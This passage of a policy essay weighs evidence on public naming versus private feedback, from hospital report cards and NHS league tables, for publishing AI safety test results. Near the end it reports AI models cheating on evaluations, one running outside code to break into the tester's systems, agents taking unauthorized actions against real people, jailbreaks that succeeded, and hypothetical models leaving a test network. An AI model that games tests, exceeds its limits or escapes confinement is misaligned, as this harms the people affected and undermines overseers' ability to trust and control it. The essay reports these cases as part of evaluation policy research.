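The result depended on a single hospital, which is useful to know but isn't a good reason to leave that hospital out. The Alliance named it and its care got worse, so a test of naming should count it. A decline at a large hospital also affects more patients than an improvement at a small one. Leaving out an exception would be a bigger problem with AI, where one of the industry's five developers could have most of the users.

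The experiment is decent evidence that naming gets poor performers to work on the fault in question. It is much weaker evidence that naming improves care more, on average, than private feedback does.

### Reputation or lost customers?

Naming a company puts pressure on it only if the company expects to lose something, most obviously customers. In Wisconsin, Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by people insured through the Alliance, in the year before the report and the year after. They detected no movement of patients away from the low-rated hospitals or toward the high-rated ones.

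In the earlier survey, named hospitals with poor scores thought the report would harm their public image, and those with good scores thought it would help, but neither group expected it to change their market share. They were right about their image. Before publication, 40% of the local people surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Just afterward, 63% of those who had come across the report could. But only 4% of them used the report to choose or recommend a hospital in the first couple of months, and 10% over two years, although nearly half talked to someone about it in that time.

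This suggests that the hospitals responded mainly to protect their reputations. Professional pride is probably part of it, but a bad reputation can also cost money. Hospitals in the area raised an average of $250,000 a year from donors, and a bad reputation may make it harder to recruit doctors and nurses. But a hospital's reputation can recover without any improvement in care. Two years after publication, only 46% of people who had come across the report could name a low-rated hospital, not much better than before it came out.

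Wisconsin was a poor place to test whether named hospitals lose patients, because more than 85% of doctors in the area worked with only one hospital or its partners. A patient who wanted to change hospitals would usually have had to change doctors too. Hibbard and colleagues suggest that the threat of losing patients could add to the pressure to improve in places where switching is easier.

New York's experience gives some reason to doubt this. The state has published death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation to restore blood flow to the heart, since 1989. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006) found that patients who picked a hospital or surgeon from the top of the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. Yet market share did not shift from bad performers to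 good ones afterward. Instead, the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report.

Professional buyers seem to have taken more notice of published results than patients did. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of New York's managed care organizations, insurers that choose which doctors their members can use. They were less likely to sign contracts with surgeons whose patients died more often than expected. A bank choosing an AI agent is more like these insurers than like a patient with chest pains, because it has the time and staff to compare suppliers. Voters can also change chatbots more easily than patients can change doctors. Developers may therefore have more reason than hospitals to fear losing customers, but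 the hospital evidence doesn't show that developers would lose them.

### Heart surgery in New York and elsewhere

New York's heart surgery reports, which publish annual results for each hospital and surgeon, are the most famous success of public naming. In the first three years, risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. *Achieving and Sustaining Improved Quality* (Chassin, 2002) credits the reports with prompting many hospitals to improve their heart surgery programs.

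Hospitals that started out worst improved most. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) reports that risk-adjusted mortality fell from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best group of hospitals, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle group and from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst. Some of the drop in the worst group was probably chance, since a hospital with an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next. Chance can't easily explain the fall across the whole state, but part of that fall came from the risk adjustment, because hospitals recorded their later patients as sicker. The unadjusted death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%.

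Bypass surgery was also getting safer elsewhere. Among patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide. On those figures, more than half of New York's improvement would have happened anyway. The remaining 14 percentage points could be due to naming or to anything else New York did differently.

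*Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) examined bypass patients in Massachusetts in 1990, 1992 and 1994, when there was no statewide reporting of results there. The decline in risk-adjusted mortality was similar to those reported from New York and northern New England, so a state could apparently match New York's progress without publishing results.

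Heart surgeons in northern New England (Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont) shared their results with one another instead of publishing report cards. According to Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*, the surgeons at first distrusted figures showing that their death rates differed, and assumed that those with higher rates were treating sicker patients. Five hospitals collected their own data and found that the differences were real and came from how they cared for patients. They then compared their methods and changed them. Besides private feedback, these hospitals got detailed help from competitors, which the Wisconsin hospitals did not. But publicity and not just private feedback played a part, since the group formed in 1987 in response to federal figures on hospital deaths.

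Two other comparisons give conflicting evidence. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (2003) followed Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999. New Jersey was the only region that started a program during those years and the only one where the trend changed, with a significant fall in risk-adjusted mortality. The timing suggests that the program may have helped. In Cleveland, a coalition published hospitals' death rates for several common conditions in the 1990s. Deaths fell, but one of the studies that Campanella and colleagues review found that they fell just as fast in the rest of Ohio.

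Large improvements followed naming in New York, but that doesn't show that naming caused most of them. Massachusetts is some evidence against the claim that public pressure improves care, although surgeons there may have read about New York and wondered whether their state would be next to do the same.

### Two tests in Ontario

The most direct evidence against naming comes from Ontario. *Public versus private institutional performance reporting* (Guru, Fremes and colleagues, 2006) studied 67,693 bypass patients. Hospitals received no reports from 1991 to 1993, confidential reports from 1994 to 1998, and public reports from 1999 to 2001. Risk-adjusted mortality fell by 29% between the first period and the second, but did not fall further once the reports were public.

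This study has better controls than most. Deaths fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada while the reports were confidential, so general progress in surgery can't explain the whole drop. Hospital readmissions, which the reports did not cover, did not fall. Guru and colleagues conclude that confidential feedback may be enough in a public system where hospitals barely compete for patients.

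It's hard to conclude more than that, because Ontario gave hospitals private reports before it named them publicly. Hospitals probably fixed the easiest problems first, so publicity may have come when there was less left to improve. We can't tell from the study what would have happened if Ontario had named hospitals from the start. But the results do show that private feedback can work very well, which wasn't obvious from the Wisconsin hospitals that knew about their bleeding problem and did little. Ontario's heart surgeons valued the reports whether they were public or confidential. When Guru, Naylor and colleagues later surveyed them, 51% wanted hospitals' results to stay public.

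*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) was a large randomized trial, also in Ontario, that divided 86 hospital organizations into two groups. In January 2004 the researchers published report cards on the first group, showing how often each hospital gave heart attack and heart failure patients the recommended care, such as aspirin within six hours of arrival. The release led to 103 television, radio and newspaper stories, with an estimated audience of more than 12 million. They published the second group's results in September 2005, after they had finished collecting the data for the comparison.

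The main result was no clear difference between the two groups. For heart attacks, the first group raised the share of recommended care it provided from 57.4% to 65.6%, and the second from 56.5% to 63.6%. After adjustment for hospitals' starting levels, the difference was 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. For heart failure, it was 0.6 points.

The trial tested naming and telling together against doing nothing, because the second group had received neither publicity nor its own results when the researchers measured its care. It therefore doesn't compare naming with private feedback. Even the combination made no clear difference to the main measures.

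This result does not prove that report cards fail. The figures were about three to five years old when they were published, so a hospital could reasonably say that it had already changed. The margin of error for heart attack care ran from 2.2 points worse to 5.1 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. The publicity also affected the second group of hospitals, which the report had not yet covered. In that group, 46.7% said they had started work on heart attack care in response to the report, compared with 73.2% in the first group. That would have shrunk the difference the trial could detect. It also suggests that naming Cedar could prompt Birch to check its own model.

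Surprisingly, the proportion of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 11.7% to 9.8% in the first group and stayed at 12.2% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, or one life for every 40 patients. If naming caused this difference, it would matter far more than any change in the care scores. But deaths were one of many secondary measures, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). With so many measures, one or two are likely to look significant by chance. Tu and colleagues accept that the difference may be due to chance, but point out that many hospitals made local changes that the overall scores would barely reflect. For example, ten hospitals in the first group began to let emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without first consulting a specialist.

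### What the reviews conclude

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies that meet set standards, disagree more about how to describe the evidence than about the evidence itself. The most skeptical review comes from Cochrane, an organization known for strict reviews of medical research. *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018) found only 12 studies good enough to include. In those studies, public release appeared to make little or no difference to which services patients chose or how well providers performed, and to slightly improve some patient outcomes. Cochrane rated the certainty of these findings as low and called the evidence inadequate to directly inform policy. The finding on providers' performance came from a single study of 82 providers, so it is little evidence that naming has no effect.

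Prang and colleagues accepted a wider range of study designs and reached a more favorable conclusion. They reviewed 45 studies and found "moderate" evidence that public reporting leads hospitals to do more to improve and that it improves clinical outcomes. Fifteen of 21 studies on improvement activity were positive, as were 10 of 19 on clinical outcomes. But they rated evidence as moderate if more than half of the studies showed a significant benefit, so with one fewer positive study, the rating for clinical outcomes would have been "low". For deaths alone, only six of 16 studies were clearly positive.

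Counting studies this way also hides what each one found. Prang and colleagues count the Ontario trial among those where reporting reduced deaths, although its main measures did not change significantly. Campanella and colleagues count the Ontario bypass study as evidence for public reporting, although the whole decline came while the reports were confidential.

Campanella and colleagues also pooled ten studies and found a 15% lower risk of death with public reporting. The results varied so much that this average doesn't mean much, and the reviewers rated the studies' quality as low. Splitting the studies by design is more informative. Studies that compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began found an average reduction of 15%. Studies that compared hospitals with and without reporting over the same period, which accounts for general medical progress, found 9%. The gap could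 be chance, but it is in the direction you would expect if simple before-and-after studies count progress that was happening anyway as an effect of naming.

The newest overview, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), also reports mixed results, with modest improvements overall. It warns that some surgeons avoid risky patients to protect their published figures.

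Based on the reviews, public reporting more likely than not has a small benefit on average. But most of the studies compare it with no public reporting, not with private feedback. There is little evidence on what naming an organization adds once it already has its results, apart from the Wisconsin and Ontario bypass studies, whose results conflict. The most likely explanation is that private feedback works where professionals already want to improve and have help doing so, while publicity adds most where an organization knows about a fault but has other priorities.

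### When naming works

An average over such different programs may matter less than what the successful ones had in common. Hibbard and colleagues think three things were necessary for the Wisconsin report to succeed. Readers could see at once which hospitals were best and worst, the report reached a large part of the community, and hospitals expected another one within a year or two. They also note that the report showed real differences between hospitals, which many reports don't.

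Less successful programs often lacked at least one of these. In Japan, hospital groups that joined a government project chose many of their own quality measures and published the results on their websites or by other means. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients with acute myocardial infarction* (Yamana, Kodan and colleagues, 2018) compared 135 of these hospitals with 135 similar ones that did not take part. About 13.2% of heart attack patients died in each group, and reporting made no detectable difference to the trend. In the United States, anyone can look up a hospital on Medicare's national website, Hospital Compare. One study in Campanella and colleagues' review found that the website did not reduce deaths from heart attacks or pneumonia beyond existing trends, though it may have helped slightly with heart failure. Few people are likely to come across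 such a website by accident, whereas people did come across the insert in the Madison newspaper that way.

Wide circulation alone isn't enough, since the Ontario trial had it. Visible differences between hospitals seem to matter too. In Wisconsin, eight of the named hospitals had poor maternity scores but only three had poor heart scores, and the two-year improvement was statistically significant only for maternity care. But the study could easily have missed a real effect in heart care because so few hospitals scored poorly there.

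It also helps if the organization can see from the published measure what to do. Prang and colleagues point out that hospitals often improved on measures such as how quickly they operated on a broken hip, but not on the rate of cesarean births. A slow hospital can schedule operations sooner, but a hospital with a high cesarean rate can't see from the rate which births to handle differently. For an AI developer, "Cedar's model left the network in 40 of 100 runs" is closer to the hip surgery measure, and a C+ for safety is closer to the cesarean rate.

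Sanctions may also help. Prang and colleagues include a study of England, which published hospitals' waiting times and backed this with targets and sanctions, while Wales did not. The number of English patients waiting between nine and 12 months fell by 67%. That study can't separate the effect of publication from that of the sanctions.

Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so they are educated guesses. One condition was that the hospitals expected a second report, but the Alliance never published one, so hospitals would probably not respond to the same threat again.

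Naming also angered staff at the hospitals. On a scale of 1 to 5, staff at the named hospitals rated the validity of the report's data 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 at hospitals given private feedback, and staff at hospitals with the worst maternity scores were the most dismissive. The named hospitals still tried to raise their scores. When the researchers asked them how they would do it, 62% mentioned improving care, while 15% expected to gain only from changing how they coded their records.

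## How can a named comparison mislead or do harm?

Staff at Wisconsin's named hospitals called the report's data invalid. They had an obvious motive, but such complaints are sometimes right. Chance can rank organizations in the wrong order. Publication can also give them a reason to avoid difficult cases, or to improve the figure rather than what it measures. The league tables England introduced in 2025 show the problem of chance especially clearly, because their publisher also checks which changes are meaningful.

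### 48 moves and 18 changes

NHS England, which runs the health service, ranks all NHS trusts every quarter. It scores each trust from 1 (best) to 4 on measures such as waiting times and finances, averages the scores, and sorts the trusts into four segments. A trust in financial deficit can't rise above segment 3. In *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards*, the government promised the best trusts more freedom over their budgets and said senior managers at persistently failing ones could lose pay.

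In the last quarter of 2025/26, 48 NHS trusts changed segment for reasons other than the deficit rule. Only 18 trusts had a change in average score that could be distinguished from normal variation with 95% confidence, according to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*. So at least 30 trusts changed segment without a clear change in performance. *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table*, in the trade journal HSJ, reports that six acute hospital trusts moved up or down their table by 30 places or more.

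A trust's segment also doesn't reliably show whether its score has clearly changed. In the second quarter, NHS England counted 32 trusts that changed segment for reasons other than the deficit rule. For 24 of them, the change in score was too small to be significant and may have been noise. Another nine trusts had significant changes in score but stayed in the same segment, so anyone watching only the segments would have missed more than half of the 17 significant changes.

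An NHS trust near a boundary can cross it after a tiny change. Where no agreed standard exists, NHS England also ranks trusts by performance and spreads their scores evenly from 1 to 4. *NHS league tables*, by NHS Providers, the body that represents trusts, points out that this turns small differences into large ones when results are close together. If every trust saw between 90% and 93% of its patients on time, the best would still score 1 and the worst 4. A trust whose own results never changed could also move up the ranking because others got worse.

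Even 18 may be too many. About one unchanged trust in 20 crosses the 95% limits by chance, which would be roughly ten of England's 200 or so trusts each quarter. Three of the 18, though, also crossed a much stricter limit, which chance would rarely explain. A statistically significant change can also occur without any change in care. In the second quarter, the score of Oxleas, a London trust, worsened by 0.54 points after changes in reporting lengthened its recorded waiting list.

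### What the statisticians objected to

NHS England picks out the significant changes with a funnel plot. Each dot is an organization, placed from left to right by how much data there is on it and vertically by its result. Two curved lines mark how far a result could differ from the average by chance. The lines are far apart on the left, where data is scarce, and draw closer together to the right, forming a funnel. Dots outside the lines deserve a closer look, since those between them may differ from the average only by chance.

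A ranking leaves out the uncertainty in the results behind it. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, analyzed the exam results of 21,654 students at 325 English schools and colleges. Even after adjusting for students' earlier grades, they estimated that the data couldn't show which school did better in about two-thirds of all possible pairs. They thought a ranking could help to find extreme cases worth investigating, but couldn't be used to judge any one school. They called official support for league tables of results "misplaced", even when the tables were adjusted.

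Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, calculated how uncertain the ranks of 52 British fertility clinics were. 10,000 times, a computer picked a success rate for each clinic that was plausible given its results, then ranked the clinics on those rates. One clinic was 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th. Another fell 22 places in a year, although the drop in its success rate could easily have been due to chance.

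The clinics did differ, though. Eighteen were significantly better or worse than the national average, and the order was fairly consistent from year to year. The table was informative about some clinics but overstated what was known about the rest.

### Two models, 200 runs each

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose the institute gives new models from Alder and Elm a harder job and runs it 200 times with each. Alder's model misbehaves in 8 runs and Elm's in 16. A newspaper could truthfully report that Elm's model misbehaved twice as often. To find out whether that would hold up in general, we need the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

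√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.0237, or 2.37 percentage points

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap.

| | 200 runs each | 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's model misbehaves | 8 times (4%) | 40 times (4%) |
| Elm's model misbehaves | 16 times (8%) | 80 times (8%) |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.6 to 8.6 points | 1.9 to 6.1 points |
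| Funnel limits around the 6% average | 2.7% to 9.3% | 4.5% to 7.5% |

With 200 runs, the interval includes zero and both models are inside the funnel, so we can't be confident that Alder's model is safer. We can be if the rates stay the same over 1,000 runs.

The smaller test still provides some evidence. If a computer simulated the true rates using Marshall and Spiegelhalter's method, Alder's model would do better in about 95% of the simulations, and a bank that had to pick one of the two should lean toward it. But a newspaper looking for the worst of five models has a harder problem. Even if all five had a true rate of exactly 6%, testing each with 200 runs would produce an average gap of about 4 percentage points between the best and worst results.

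Running a model another 800 times is much easier than finding another 800 patients, but the calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Running 20 tasks ten times each provides less information than running 200 different tasks once. More runs also don't make the comparison fair if the institute tested Alder's model with its safety filters on and Elm's with them off.

Noise is a good reason not to rank the four models that passed, but it gives the institute no reason to withhold Cedar's name. Cedar's model left the network in 40 of 100 runs (95% interval about 30% to 50%), and no other model's rate was above 4%.

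### Turning away the sickest patients

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Risk adjustment is meant to remove the advantage of refusing them. New York divides a surgeon's death rate by the rate expected given how sick the patients were, then multiplies by the state average. In the figures for 1990–92 that Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reproduce, one surgeon lost 3.26% of patients and another lost 2.49%. The first surgeon had much sicker patients and so had the lower adjusted rate, 2.4% against 3.4%.

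Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why surgeons may prefer healthy patients even when results are adjusted for risk. Doctors can see things about a patient that never reach the database, so the adjustment doesn't account for them. Weak surgeons can look good by operating only on patients whom almost any surgeon could treat successfully. Surgeons may also fear bad luck, because a few unexpected deaths can hurt a reputation far more than a few unexpected survivals can help it.

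Avoidance is hard to measure because a patient whom every surgeon refuses never appears in the surgery statistics. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Report cards could change who had surgery but were unlikely to change who was hospitalized with a heart attack. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania, which published surgeons' results, with trends in other states.

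After the report cards came out, surgeons did more bypass operations but shifted them toward healthier patients. Patients were better matched to hospitals, as hoped, but costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. Hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover, according to the summary in the University of Bristol's *Is more information better?*. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

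This can be true even though New York's death rates fell. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 patients are ordinary cases with a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other 200 are severe cases, with a 10% risk of dying if they have surgery and a 20% risk if they don't. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die and the published death rate is 3.6%. If they turn away half of the severe cases, 26 of their 900 patients die and the published rate falls to 2.9%. But 20 of the 100 patients they turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 36 to 46.

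In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. The evidence of net harm is less certain because it depends on the assumption that New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trends as other states. The study also ended two years after Pennsylvania's report cards could first have had an effect, which may be too soon to see hospitals improve.

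Later work supports the finding of avoidance more strongly than the finding of harm. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in the medical journal JAMA, studied angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery without major surgery. In states that published results, 37.7% of Medicare patients with heart attacks had the procedure, compared with 42.7% in nearby states that didn't. Overall death rates did not differ significantly. Chen and Meinecke found that public report cards led to both patient selection and better quality, according to a 2012 Healthcare Economist blog post, *do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality*. The 2026 review by Leivaditis and colleagues adds that publication may make surgeons less willing to try new techniques and be unfair to hospitals that take the most complex patients.

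A demanding test can make an AI developer look worse, much as a high-risk patient can make a doctor look worse. Suppose Birch lets outside experts attack its model for three months with the filters off, while Damson gives them a week with the ordinary product. The experts will probably find more wrong with Birch's model, and a table that counts findings will then make the more open company look more dangerous. Unequal access of this kind is documented, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. The idea that any developer has refused a hard test to protect its position in a table is conjecture.

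The remedy follows from the study by Dranove and colleagues, which counted everyone at risk, not just the people who had the operation. An institute could offer every developer the same test, publish how many hours it spent on each model, and list "declined" as a result. Otherwise Damson benefits from refusing the test without readers knowing that it refused.

### Improving the number instead

Organizations can also improve a figure without changing which cases they take. New York's adjustment depends on hospitals recording how sick their patients are. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, according to Goldstein and Spiegelhalter. Patients' health is unlikely to have worsened that much in two years. Some hospitals may have started recording a real condition that they used to leave out, but that also lowers the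 adjusted death rate. If extra diagnoses raise a surgeon's expected death rate from 3% to 4%, the adjusted rate falls by a quarter even though just as many patients die. Some Californian hospitals reportedly sent dying patients home early because the state counted only deaths in the hospital.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the best-known account of such gaming, examines the "star ratings" and targets that England imposed on its health service in the early 2000s. Bevan and Hood acknowledge that reported waiting times improved dramatically. But some hospitals, required to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, left people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients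 lost some of their sight as a result.

Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) warns that the current tables could lead trusts to focus on whatever quickly improves their rank. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

In AI, the equivalent would be training to the test. If the institute published the practice network it uses, Cedar could train its model never to leave that network, and the model might still leave others. The face analysis audits are partial evidence, because two companies did best on the task that auditors had publicly tested, though that could be ordinary prioritizing. Outsiders can't easily establish whether any developer has trained on a safety test specifically to raise a published grade, so this is conjecture for now.

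Submitting a different version from the one on sale is better documented, although the clearest case concerns popularity rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A developer that can choose which result to publish benefits from chance as well as quality, since the best of 27 scores will usually be a lucky one. An institute can prevent this by testing the version that customers get, choosing the date itself and publishing every result.

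A developer might also decide not to look for dangers that it would have to publish. This too is conjecture, and such a decision would leave little evidence, but the English tables show how a scoring rule can reward not looking. According to the *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, NHS England leaves a measure out of a trust's average when the trust submits no data on it. A trust that would score 1, 1 and 4 on three measures averages 2, but if it submits no data for the third, it averages 1, the best possible score. In the third quarter of 2025/26, the score of University Hospitals Birmingham improved by 0.32 points. The trust had cut its waiting times, but data problems had also removed one of its measures, according to NHS England. There is no suggestion that the trust did this on purpose, and NHS England says it investigates such gaps.

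An AI scorecard that averaged only the tests a developer had chosen to run would give developers an incentive to skip tests they might do badly on. Giving a missing test the worst score would remove that incentive, but it would also punish a small company that couldn't afford the test. NHS England takes a more careful approach with some patient safety measures, publishing them without scoring them so as not to penalize open reporting.

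### Can better tables solve this?

Defenders of league tables accept many of these criticisms and want to fix the tables. Even the trusts' representatives say that, with the right safeguards, the tables can become "a valuable tool for public awareness". A Health Foundation analysis from November 2026 identifies five problems with the current approach and proposes solutions, including simpler and more consistent tables, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026).

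The easiest fix is to publish an interval for each rank. NHS England already does this, and in its example a trust near the top of the table could rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. That interval is wide because the trust does very well on some measures and badly on others, so collecting more data wouldn't necessarily narrow it. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found no consistent relationship between how trusts rank on emergency waits and how they rank on planned operations or cancer diagnosis. When performance is that uneven, separate results are more useful than an average with an interval. A developer could similarly be good at keeping its models inside a network and bad at preventing them from giving dangerous medical advice.

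Bands are another option. In 2025/26, before NHS England applied the deficit rule, a quarter of trusts had to be in the bottom segment, however much everyone improved. For 2026/27, it has replaced the quarters with fixed thresholds, so in principle every trust can avoid the bottom segment. But a trust that scores 2.33 is in segment 2 and one that scores 2.34 is in segment 3, and NHS England says that trusts on either side of a boundary are unlikely to differ significantly. Bands based on funnel limits would work better. An institute could sort models into those clearly worse than the average, those clearly better, and those it can't distinguish from the average. After 200 runs, Alder and Elm would both be in the middle band.

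The way a comparison is presented also affects whether it misleads. Sanderson and McKee, in a commentary on Marshall and Spiegelhalter, suggested ordering a table's rows by something other than performance, such as geography, and showing several years' ranks so that readers could see how much they vary. Adab, Rouse and colleagues, in *Performance league tables*, proposed replacing league tables with control charts, which flag only results outside the range expected by chance. They believed organizations would find these charts less threatening.

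A right of reply would let developers point out errors that no formula can catch. NHS Providers asked for a reliable way for trusts to challenge the factual accuracy of their ratings. Elm might know that the institute tested a version Elm had withdrawn in March, or that a broken tool caused half of the failures. Developers could also use objections to delay publication, so the institute would need to set a deadline for replies and print any remaining disagreement beside the result.

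These repairs work much better against noise than against avoidance or gaming. In the invented example, more data would only have narrowed the interval around the misleading 2.9% death rate, because the patients whom surgeons turned away would still be missing. To prevent such omissions, the institute has to control what it tests, and much of that control requires the developer's cooperation.

Keeping results private doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter discuss a scheme that gave schools private feedback on their exam results. It avoided some of the abuses of public tables, but they thought its secrecy made it easier for schools to quote only the flattering figures. If Elm received its results privately, it could likewise tell customers only about the tests it had passed.

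## What do AI testers, regulators and scientific panels do now?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some safety findings under pseudonyms, some as industry-wide trends, and some with the developer named. It has not publicly explained how it chooses among these approaches. California officials have less choice, because the state's law on advanced AI requires them to keep developers' names out of the incident figures they publish.

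### Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow

In May 2024, UK AISI released its first detailed test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The report covers five language models from major companies, all already in public use, and identifies them only by color. A color stands for the same model throughout, so readers can piece together a partial profile of each one. The Green model did slightly worse than human experts on chemistry and biology questions. It finished fewer than 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue finished 20–40%. Green was also the most likely to help with harmful requests. It complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions when testers asked without trying to trick it.

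A company that had built its customer service on Green would have wanted to know that. The names mattered less for another AISI finding. When testers tried basic attacks on four of the models, each one complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts, so buyers couldn't have avoided the flaw by switching among them.

Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that AISI had not said whose models it tested or whether they were the latest versions. Without knowing the versions, readers couldn't tell whether the results still applied to any model on sale.

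AISI gave no reason for the colors, and the candor claim doesn't obviously explain them. The attacks used only the developers' standard customer interface, so AISI could probably have done much of this work without the developers' help. It did send each developer detailed findings on its own model. Three months earlier, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI had promised to publish "a select portion" of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The name of a chatbot that anyone can use doesn't clearly fall under any of these. AISI may have wanted to keep the companies' goodwill because it had just begun testing models before their release, which required their cooperation, but this is a guess.

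### AISI began naming models in 2024

AISI published both anonymized and named results in 2024, so it did not simply move from anonymity that year to names in 2026. In November 2024, six months after publishing the color-coded results, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the summary from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, also names three models used for comparison: the earlier Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

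The institutes said the comparison was meant only to show how much the new Sonnet had improved, and their summary gives scores for "the best-performing reference model" without naming it. Of 40 cybersecurity challenges, the new Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). A newspaper could have reported this as one company beating another, although the institutes warned that small differences might be within the margin of error.

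The report included an unfavorable result for Anthropic. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and in most cases they worked. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model, and the public got them four weeks after the release. The British institute withheld all its biology results, while the Americans published theirs. An institute can therefore name the developer and still protect sensitive information by leaving out a subject.

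Later reports also named developers. UK AISI's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In November 2025 AISI published tests of whether three Claude models were misaligned, meaning inclined to act against their developers' or users' intentions. One was a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

A month later, AISI left the names out again.

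### Trends with and without names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI wrote that it wanted to illustrate broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", so many of the graphs show only the best result by any model up to each date. The UK government said the report was meant to strengthen transparency and improve public understanding, but did not discuss whether transparency should include naming developers.

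This format works well for some questions. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. A minister who wants to know how quickly AI is getting better at hacking can use that figure without knowing which company is ahead.

AISI's report is less useful on safeguards. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other. The executive summary doesn't name either model. A bank choosing between them would probably care about the 40-fold difference more than any other number in the report. Policymakers would also want to know whether the same company made both. If so, it greatly improved its safeguards in six months, but if not, one developer may have been far behind another, which might call for a different response.

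By May 2026, UK AISI was naming models and their developers when it published capability trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since exceeded even that faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend. Because AISI named the models, outsiders can compare them with whatever Anthropic and OpenAI release next.

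The names also help prevent confusion about versions. AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview since its previous post, and only the newer version had completed both of AISI's simulated corporate attacks. That version completed one of them, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each, the gap could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish which model is better.

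The aim of showing trends doesn't explain why AISI's December report didn't name the models, because AISI pursued the same aim five months later and did name models.

### Good at hacking, or bad at following rules

AISI named GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it has tested on cyber tasks. A developer may not mind being named for such a result, because it suggests that the product works, even though it also suggests danger. A report that a model breaks rules is less welcome, and AISI has been inconsistent about naming the models in such reports.

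In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going beyond its limits to reach the goal. The post names several of the models and quotes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview on what they had done. In what the post calls a "stand-out case", a model was given a task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. It kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI did not name this model, though the case was the most alarming in the post.

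Weeks later, AISI did name the models responsible for the 19 unauthorized actions in its July exercise. The obvious difference is that the cheating model had attacked AISI, which suffered no damage, while the agents in the July exercise had targeted real people and a public software project. AISI had to notify GitHub, which the agents had used, and contact others who were affected. It is harder to keep a name secret once outsiders are involved, but AISI has not said that this is why it treated the two cases differently.

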